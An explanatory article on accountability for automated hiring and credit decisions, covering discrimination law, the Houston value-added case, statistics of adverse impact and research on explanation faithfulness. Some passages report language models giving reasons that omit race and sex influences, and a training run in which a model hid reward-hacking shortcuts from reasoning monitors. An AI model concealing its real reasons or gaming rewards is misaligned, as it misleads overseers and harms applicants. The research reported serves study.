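# Accountability for automated decisions in hiring and credit: how a model's reasons can be questioned and who can be sued

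## How a model decides about a person, and how a court examines a decision

Automated decision-making in hiring and credit means using software to decide, or help decide, whom to hire or lend to. Lenders have scored borrowers by formula for decades. Employers adopted the practice later, when online applications brought in more résumés than recruiters could read. Much of the newer software uses a learned model, a program whose decision rule was fitted to past data by a computer rather than written by a person.

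Most of the American law on automated hiring and credit decisions predates the software. Federal statutes of the 1960s and 1970s forbid employers and lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits, but legislators wrote them with managers and loan officers in mind. A lawyer can question a manager under oath about why an applicant was rejected. Disputes over automated decisions concern what can replace that questioning, whether the employer or the software's supplier is liable, and whether people rejected by the same model can sue together.

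### From an application to a refusal

Suppose a 52-year-old woman applies online for a job as a claims handler at an insurance company. Software converts her résumé and application form into inputs, mostly numbers: 24 years of work, a 14-month gap, the share of the skills in the job posting that also appear in her résumé. It may add data collected about her by others. A model combines the inputs into a single score, 0.41. The insurer's cut-off is 0.50, so the system sends her a refusal, perhaps within minutes. Other employers rank the applicants instead of using a cut-off. A recruiter then reads the top 50, and the applicant ranked 300th hears nothing. Lenders score loan applications in much the same way, using income and repayment history instead of a résumé.

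Besides the applicant, up to three parties are involved in the decision. The insurer is the deployer, the firm that uses the model to decide about people. The vendor built the model and licenses it. A data supplier may have sold some of the facts used. Each may know only part of how the decision was made. The deployer knows the job and the cut-off but may never have seen how the model works. The vendor has the model but may know nothing about this applicant. A data supplier whose file contains a mistake may not know that anyone used it to fill a job.

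The vendor builds the model by fitting it to past records. Suppose it has records of 20,000 people its customers hired, with each person's résumé and a note of whether the person was still in the job after a year. In the simplest kind of model, the program calculates a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates a score for every past employee and compares it with what happened, counting 1 for those who stayed and 0 for those who left. Someone who stayed but scored 0.4 produces an error of 0.6. The computer squares all the errors, adds them up, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the total smaller. It repeats this for many rounds until the total stops falling, and the weights at that point are the rule the model uses to score people.

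People wrote the fitting program, picked the records, chose a year's stay as the mark of success and set the cut-off, and a lawyer can ask about each of those choices. But if the finished model has a negative weight on gaps in employment, the program calculated that weight from the records. Nobody wrote a rule to mark down people with gaps, so no email or policy manual contains one. Old prejudice can enter a model in the same way. If the vendor had fitted its model to recruiters' past invitations to interview, and those recruiters had passed over older people, the weights that best matched the record would lower older applicants' scores too. Deleting the date of birth would not reliably prevent this, because the year of a degree carries nearly the same information.

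### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

An applicant who wants to question a score can fail for different reasons, which Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley, distinguished in a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning. One reason is secrecy. The vendor knows how the model works, or has files from which an expert could find out, but withholds this information as a trade secret. A judge can remedy this by ordering the vendor to hand over the files, usually on condition that only the lawyers and their experts see them.

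An applicant may also lack the expertise to understand a model, even with the complete model in hand, just as most people cannot read source code. Statisticians and engineers can be hired as expert witnesses, but their fees will seldom be worth paying for an applicant who has lost a single job.

Complexity has no comparable remedy. Anyone can read a weighted sum of ten inputs. A modern model may instead add up the results of several hundred decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no tests) or pass the inputs through millions of weights, so that the effect of any one fact depends on all the others. A gap of 14 months might lower one applicant's score and raise another's. The only complete statement of such a rule is the model itself, so even the engineers who built it can't give a shorter one without leaving something out.

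### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston Independent School District's teacher ratings between 2011 and 2015 are a good example of secrecy, though the case concerned dismissal, not hiring. The facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District. The district rated teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much each had raised pupils' test results. It licensed the calculation from the software company SAS, whose system, EVAAS, compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing that result by its standard error (roughly, how far chance alone would typically shift it) produced an index, which was converted into one of five ratings. The lowest rating covered any index below −2.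 One expert observed that a teacher at −2.01 does not differ meaningfully from one at −1.99, yet the two received different ratings.

A low rating could lead to a teacher losing their job. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30 percent the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added data a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, it "exited", in its own word, between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers.

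Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. Neither they nor the district could get the equations, the source code or the full test data, because SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone to do so, and it conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The teachers' expert tried and failed, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher had. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a single mistaken score without buying a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's report. The court concluded from this that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

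The union and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. A teacher under contract has a property interest in the job, and courts in that region had long held that a public employer must give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 appeal decision about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed over drug tests after the laboratory samples had been destroyed. The appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith reasoned that Houston's teachers were in a worse position, because a second laboratory can at least confirm a drug test when the sample survives.

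The district answered that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge accepted this, but said that if SAS kept its secrets, a public employer could not dismiss people based on them, and that the proper remedy was to strike down the policy.

The win was narrower than the "black box" language might suggest, because the U.S. District Court only allowed this claim to go to trial and rejected the rest. One rejected claim was that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be rationally connected to the district's aims. One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores correlated with effectiveness, at least if effectiveness means raising test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The judge considered a score inaccurate if SAS had miscalculated it by its own method. He treated the complaint that a correctly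 calculated score misjudged a teacher as a separate one, and rejected it.

The parties settled without a trial in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores for as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 toward legal costs and to have a panel of staff and officials discuss appraisals.

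### How a court examines a human decision

The claims handler cannot use the Houston teachers' argument. Due process binds governments, and it protected jobs the teachers already had, whereas she was an applicant rejected by a private insurer. In the United States she can turn to discrimination law, but its procedures developed around decisions made by people.

The more familiar kind of claim is disparate treatment, in which the employer treated someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. It requires proof of motive, which managers rarely write down. Courts usually follow the order of proof that the Supreme Court set out in McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom the aircraft maker had laid off, took part in protests against the company and later applied for a mechanic's job it had advertised. The company rejected him, citing the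 protests. Under the Court's scheme, the applicant must first show that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, that he was rejected, and that the employer kept looking. The employer must then state a lawful reason. The applicant may then try to prove that this reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. The Court suggested that Green look for white employees who had done something comparably serious and kept their jobs.

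Evidence of pretext tends to be ordinary. A manager may have given one reason in an email and another a year later, or hired a 31-year-old with the same shortcoming that had supposedly ruled out a 52-year-old applicant. A jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination, but it does not have to.

Lawyers find such evidence through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents, put written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses under oath in person, which is called a deposition. In Houston, the admission that nobody audited the scores came from a written answer. A witness for the district confirmed at a deposition that teachers who tried to calculate their own scores would not arrive at the same numbers. The request for SAS's algorithms failed because the district replied that it did not have them. People misreport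 their own reasons even when they mean to be honest, but a lawyer can test their testimony against the documents.

When a learned model replaces the manager, the routine fails at the step where the employer gives its reason. The insurer will say that the applicant's score fell below the cut-off. Her lawyer can't expose this reason as false, because it is true, but it doesn't explain why the score was low. The lawyer can depose the executive who bought the software and the engineer who fitted it, and quite possibly neither will know. The applicant can still prove disparate treatment if someone left evidence of a motive, for instance by feeding age into the model to screen people out, or by choosing one model over another because it rejected more older applicants. If the bias came from the data and nobody noticed, there may be no motive to find.

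### Liability without intent

Disparate impact, the other main theory in discrimination law, does not require a discriminatory motive. It means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court adopted it in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both held back Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the company could still be liable because Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as at motives.

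Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the order of proof in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt. For a hiring model, the practice would be the score together with its cut-off, and the alternative might be the same model refitted without one of its inputs. No step requires anyone to explain why the model gave a particular person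 a particular score.

In the same opinion, dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel attacks disparate impact theory as federal agencies have applied it. The office argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to manage their results by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 for doing so. The office would use disparate impact only to detect probable intent to discriminate. Selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, and applicants would need firm proof that the procedure caused the disparity and that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Under that reading, most hiring models fitted to some measure of job performance would probably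 be safe from these claims, whatever their effects.

Courts do not have to follow the opinion. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), advised employers that they can still face disparate impact claims because the opinion lacks the force of law. The larger change is in who brings these claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these statutes, explained in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how to assess the effects of AI hiring tools under the existing rules. It has since decided to stop investigating on the basis of disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected, citing the biases that AI hiring tools can contain. The decision leaves private plaintiffs to bring most of the federal claims.

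### A worked example: 300 passes against 210

Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply to the insurer, and the model passes 300 of the younger group and 210 of the older. The pass rates are 30 percent and 21 percent, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

Federal agencies have long measured such ratios against the "four-fifths rule" in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. They generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The model's ratio is 0.70, and it would have had to pass 240 of the older applicants to reach 0.80. The guidelines may not last, because the EEOC plans to rescind its part of them. National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that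 the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December.

The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, so statisticians also ask how easily chance could have produced the gap. If age made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's chance of passing would be the overall rate, 510 out of 2,000, or 0.255. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 1,000 is then

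√(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0195.

The actual difference is 0.09, or about 4.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in a million. Courts have generally become suspicious at two or three standard errors.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If 3 of 10 younger applicants and 2 of 10 older ones passed, the ratio would be worse, at 0.67, but the gap would be only half a standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 30 and 27 percent, the ratio would be better, at 0.90, but the gap would be 4.7 standard errors. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a large difference based on small numbers and may act on a small difference that is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

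Luck is a very poor explanation for the disparity in the insurer's case, but that doesn't prove the model caused it. Suppose the 2,000 people had applied for two different jobs, one with a pass rate of 60 percent and the other with a pass rate of 10 percent, regardless of age. If 400 of the younger applicants and 220 of the older ones chose the easier job, exactly 300 younger and 210 older applicants would pass, even though neither job's screening treated the ages differently. This is why the law makes the applicant tie the disparity to a particular practice, and why experts in these cases argue over which applicants to compare.

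Even a disparity that comes from the model is not necessarily a violation. Age falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, and the four-fifths rule in the guidelines covers only race, sex and ethnic group, so it applies here only by analogy. The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to age in 2005, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its 2026 opinion. But employers can defend themselves more easily under the age statute, because they win if they show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The numbers are also not evidence that anyone at the insurer or the vendor wanted younger staff.

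The pass rates also cannot settle what happened to the woman of 52. At the younger group's pass rate, 300 of the older applicants would have passed instead of 210. About 90 of the 790 who failed would therefore have passed, but the calculation does not identify which 90. This gap matters again when a court decides on certification, which determines whether a case may go forward for a whole group.

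## Asking a recruiter and asking a hiring model for reasons

A manager who testifies about why an applicant was rejected may honestly give the wrong reason. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1970s. These errors matter because critics who call a hiring model a black box usually compare it with a person who could have explained the decision. Some newer hiring software can also give reasons when asked. It uses a language model, which is trained to read and produce text and can describe a candidate's shortcomings as fluently as any recruiter. An explanation from either a recruiter or a model is useful as evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible.

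### How well people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collected the best-known evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. In one experiment, interviewers pretending to conduct a consumer survey asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no.

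In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average share of expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

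Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the experiment closest to hiring. Women read a long application folder for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The versions differed in whether the folder described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and in whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how much these details had affected each rating. The researchers compared ratings across versions to calculate how much each detail had actually affected them. A separate group guessed what effect such details would have without seeing the folder.

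The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence but had almost no idea what had shaped their other judgments. In every case, their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had made no decision. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons apply a general theory of what would cause such a choice, rather than remembering how they decided. They are right when the theory happens to fit. Reports about intelligence were accurate because most people know that a superb academic record makes someone seem intelligent.

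On this account, a recruiter can report some of her reasons fairly accurately and others poorly. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate where a profession teaches explicit rules, and gave university admissions officials as an example. A recruiter who says she turned someone down for lacking a required license is probably right. She is less likely to know whether she was influenced by the candidate's quiet voice or by having just read an outstanding file. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the details that influenced them. Their subjects answered within seconds or minutes, whereas a deposition in a discrimination case may come years after the rejection.

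The evidence has weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted several. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position only to avoid looking foolish. A detail could also change the outcome without being the main cause, so a subject who named something else was not always mistaken. Each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one per detail. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that readers had some access to their reasons.

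Later work has supported a more moderate version of the claim. Wilson and Dunn's review, *Self-Knowledge*, still concluded that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) complained that people constantly cited the 1977 research program but nobody had continued it. The researchers used a new method. They asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had not chosen, and asked why they preferred it. Many people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

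A lawyer gets less from a manager's testimony than people assume when they compare it with a black-box model. The testimony is useful mostly because the lawyer can check it against other evidence, such as an email, a colleague's recollection or the file of the person who got the job.

### Résumés with the names changed

Researchers can test for bias without asking anyone for reasons, by changing the name on a résumé and seeing whether the decision changes. Economists first tested employers this way. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented résumés in answer to about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

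Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran the same kind of test on language models. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and made versions that differed only in name and pronouns, to signal whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. They then instructed each model to screen each candidate for an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-source models. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness.

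With a bare prompt, the warnings seemed to work, and the four open-source models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description in the prompt, the gap for one open-source model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap was 12 points.

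All of the gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The race gaps were the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. The sex gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it. The direction of the gaps does not make them lawful, because Title VII protects White and male applicants on the same terms as everyone else.

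Whether an 11-point gap between two groups' recommendation rates meets the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. If a model recommends 40 percent of candidates on average, the groups' rates would be about 45.5 and 34.5 percent, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. If it recommends 80 percent on average, the ratio would be 0.87, which is above the threshold.

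Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, on some résumés and Georgetown or Emory on others. The open-source models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also signal prestige or a field of study, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

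These figures are not a direct guide to software in use today, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the experiment did not cover age or disability. Small changes to a prompt can create or remove a gap, and this is the finding most likely to last. When Karvonen and Marks asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason in writing before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent.

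### What the models wrote about their decisions

In that last experiment, the models gave written reasons for decisions that were measurably biased, so Karvonen and Marks could check whether the reasons mentioned the bias. They searched the text for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or sex.

They then tested a reasoning model, a language model whose training rewards it for working through a problem in writing before it answers. Some researchers had hoped that this written reasoning would reflect a model's actual reasons more accurately. Claude 4 Sonnet, used in this mode, recommended Black and female candidates for interview at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when only the name and pronouns changed. The model's reasoning for those 63 contained no acknowledgement that the candidate's race or sex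 had played a part.

In one pair, the model received the same résumé, from an engineer with a military background and about 20 years of experience, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended interviewing Williams despite some problems with the résumé's format, and treated the government experience as transferable. It advised against interviewing Baker, citing the same government background and format. Either explanation would look reasonable alone, so a recruiter who saw only Baker's file, with its list of strengths and concerns, would have no reason to suspect a problem.

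Side by side, though, the two texts allow the kind of comparison that the Supreme Court recommended to Percy Green in McDonnell Douglas. The match is closer than any Green could have found among his co-workers, because the qualifications are identical word for word.

### Why written reasoning can leave out a cause

A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, choosing each piece by running calculations on all the preceding text. That text includes the candidate's name, so the name can affect every choice. It might make a phrase about transferable skills slightly more likely and a phrase about outdated experience slightly less likely, and the answer then follows naturally from what the model has already written. Nothing in this process makes the text list the inputs that influenced it.

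Training also affects which reasons a model gives. Models learn from human writing, in which people justify hiring decisions by experience and skills. Developers then train them further to give answers people approve of, and few people would approve of a hiring note that cited race. A model will therefore rarely write such a note, whether or not race affected the decision. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects also gave the reasons people usually give for that kind of choice.

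Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer, than on résumés, where a plausible case for either decision is easy to write. But even on harder questions, the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

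Someone who has the model itself can look for causes without relying on its text. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for descriptions of Black candidates and for descriptions of White ones. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction **u** that tracks race. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each list of activations **v** with

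**v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**

where **v**·**u** measures how far the list lies along the race direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the Black candidates averaged 3 on this measure and the White candidates averaged 1, the edit would set everyone to 2. They did the same for sex.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in all the tests. The edit also shrank the gap between the colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks had calculated the race direction from separate invented scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This is fairly strong evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. As a side effect, one model's average interview rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent. The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could do it only with the open-source models. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that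 access.

### When training penalizes the explanation

A vendor whose model wrote "probably too old for this team" in its notes would want to stop it, but penalizing such sentences during training can make matters worse, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a good grade in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work otherwise.

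Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, though anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. The share of the model's shortcuts missing from its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

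Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the text had caused the model to stop mentioning them. The experiment was small, did not feed into any released product, and involved shortcuts rather than decisions about people. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

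If the reasons a hiring model gives contain nothing objectionable, that is weak evidence that its decisions are fair, and weaker still if the vendor trained the model to avoid objectionable statements. In a lawsuit, it would be worth asking at a deposition how the vendor trained the model to explain itself.

### The argument that models are easier to examine

If recruiters and hiring models both give unreliable reasons, the model may still be the better source of evidence, because a lawyer can test it without asking for reasons. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They accepted that a learned model can be impossible to summarize, but argued that discrimination can be proved without a summary. The proof requires knowing what the decision-maker would have done if the applicant had been of another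 race or age, which can be tested on a model but not on a recruiter.

"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" separates hiring software into two programs. The "trainer" fits a model to past data, and the "screener" is the finished model that scores applicants. The people who build the trainer have to write down what the model should predict, which facts it may use and which records it should learn from. These choices are often vague or unconscious when people do the hiring. An investigator can ask why the vendor predicted past managers' ratings instead of sales, when the managers may have been biased. The investigator can also run the screener repeatedly on altered applications to see how the scores change.

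In the previous section's example, an insurer's model passed 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 210 of 1,000 older ones. Suppose an expert reruns the model on the older applicants, with each degree dated 20 years later and nothing else changed, and finds that 85 people who had failed now pass and 5 who had passed now fail. The older group's total rises to 290, so the degree year accounts for 80 of the 90 passes that separated the groups. The expert can also name the 85 people, which would not be possible from the pass rates alone.

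A recruiter can't be tested by resubmitting the same file, because they will remember it and will behave differently if they know about the test. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems by sending résumés from invented applicants to unsuspecting employers. Their results showed discrimination across the market, but they sent an average of fewer than four résumés per advertisement, far too few to prove discrimination by any one employer.

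Rerunning the model on altered applications has limits even with perfect access. Some altered applications are implausible. Few people in the training data will have 24 years of professional experience and a degree from eight years ago, so the model's score for such an applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. The result also depends on which facts the expert chooses to change. Age can show in job titles, old software skills and the length of a career, and an expert who changes only the degree year will miss these.

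More fundamentally, a rerun may test for the wrong thing. If a model never uses race but gives heavy weight to a fact that is unrelated to performance and more common among white applicants, changing an applicant's race will not change any decision, even though the model unjustifiably harms other applicants. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, criticize discrimination research for concentrating on the effect of race itself, because this misses bias in formally race-blind decisions. They propose measuring whether similarly qualified members of different groups get different results. Their method works for both human and machine decisions, but it needs a good measure of who is qualified. If that measure comes from biased managers' ratings, the comparison will be biased too.

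### What an investigator needs for a rerun

Kleinberg and his co-authors argued that software could be easy to examine if the law required firms to keep the necessary records and produce them. At a minimum, an expert needs the version of the model that made the decision, the applicants' data as the model received it, and a log of the scores and cut-offs. To examine the trainer, the expert also needs the training data and a record of what the vendor told the program to predict.

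The Houston teachers had none of these advantages. The model that rated them was easy to test in principle, but SAS kept its software secret, which made the model harder for them to question than a head teacher would have been.

To test a language model, an expert needs the employer's prompt as well as the right model. Karvonen and Marks saw a gap between groups appear when a paragraph about company culture was added to the prompt, so an expert using the wrong prompt could test the model honestly and find nothing. A vendor could miss a gap in the same way if it checks its product with a simple prompt and then sells it to employers who write their own. Many language models also generate text partly at random and may give different answers to the same résumé, so an expert has to run each version of the résumé many times to tell the effect of a changed name from random variation.

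Vendors update their models, and the companies that rent out language models retire old versions. If an applicant rejected in March sues in November, the employer may no longer be able to run the model that rejected her. In the United States, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, but an employer that has rejected 10,000 people by automatic email may not expect one from any of them. The applicant usually has to get past an early motion to dismiss before she can demand the records, so she needs some evidence of bias before she can get the files that would best show it.

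Rerunning a hiring model can show that it marks down older applicants, but not whether an executive knew this when the company bought it. To find that out, a lawyer still needs emails and depositions.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Drawing on research into the reasons people give for their decisions, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge, for example, explains a verdict in ordinary terms, such as the seriousness of the offense, and the public accepts these reasons without asking for a brain scan, even though other influences may have been at work.

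Zerilli and his co-authors based their proposal on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behavior by beliefs and goals rather than physical mechanism. Since people justify their actions to each other in these terms, they argued, explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form. A rejected applicant should hear which considerations counted against her, and regulators should not insist on an explanation of the model's inner workings. They opposed any rule that demanded more, which mattered at the time because Europe's new data protection law had started a dispute over a right to an explanation.

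The experiments on language models create a problem for this proposal. Todd Baker's rejection came with the kind of explanation that Zerilli and his co-authors recommend. It cited his experience and how well it fitted the job, but it was useless for detecting what had happened. They could fairly answer that a human recruiter's explanation might have been just as useless. Even then, holding both explanations to the same standard would mean accepting equally bad evidence from the recruiter and the model, when better evidence is available from the model.

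In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. They applied the argument to automated transport in particular. Engineers investigating a crash would want more than the kind of explanation a driver could give, because they have to find the fault and repair it in every car that shares the software. Similarly, an employer with a biased model has to find and fix the cause of the bias.

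In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), Jocelyn Maclure objects that comparing a single human mind with a single program shows an "atomistic bias". Important human decisions are seldom made by one person alone. Courts have rules of evidence, written judgments and appeals, partly because individual judges are fallible. Evidence that people are poor at introspection therefore does not excuse an organization from justifying the decisions it automates.

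Maclure's objection fits employment law well. Courts have never needed managers to have perfect insight into themselves, because lawyers can check their testimony against evidence obtained in discovery. Removing the manager removes the testimony and some of that evidence. Requiring employers to keep model versions and logs would replace part of what is lost. Employers can comply with this duty, whereas they could not preserve a recruiter's state of mind. That is a reason for requiring only the first, even though it might look like a double standard.

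Scale is a further reason to ask more of a model than of a recruiter. A recruiter prejudiced against older applicants affects applicants to one firm, and someone turned down there can try another. If 200 employers license the same model with the same settings, the woman of 52 may get the same low score from all of them.

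## A refused loan: turning a credit score into stated reasons

In the United States, a lender has to tell a rejected applicant why it turned her down, but an employer generally does not. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and added the requirement to give reasons in 1976. Lawyers call the letter that states those reasons an adverse action notice.

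The duty has two purposes, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. The notice should also show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their position or correct a mistake in their records. Both purposes depend on a faithful explanation. A lender that refuses a woman because of her race but blames her income avoids the deterrent, and an applicant who is given the wrong reason has no cause to check the information that led to the refusal.

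When lenders used scorecards, they could give faithful reasons for a refusal fairly easily. A scorecard assigns points to each fact about the applicant, and the total determines the decision, so a clerk could look up where the applicant had lost points. Many learned models don't assign points to individual facts, so the lender has to work out the reasons separately, often with a feature attribution method, which divides the score among the inputs.

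### What the lender has to disclose

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must be in writing and either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer.

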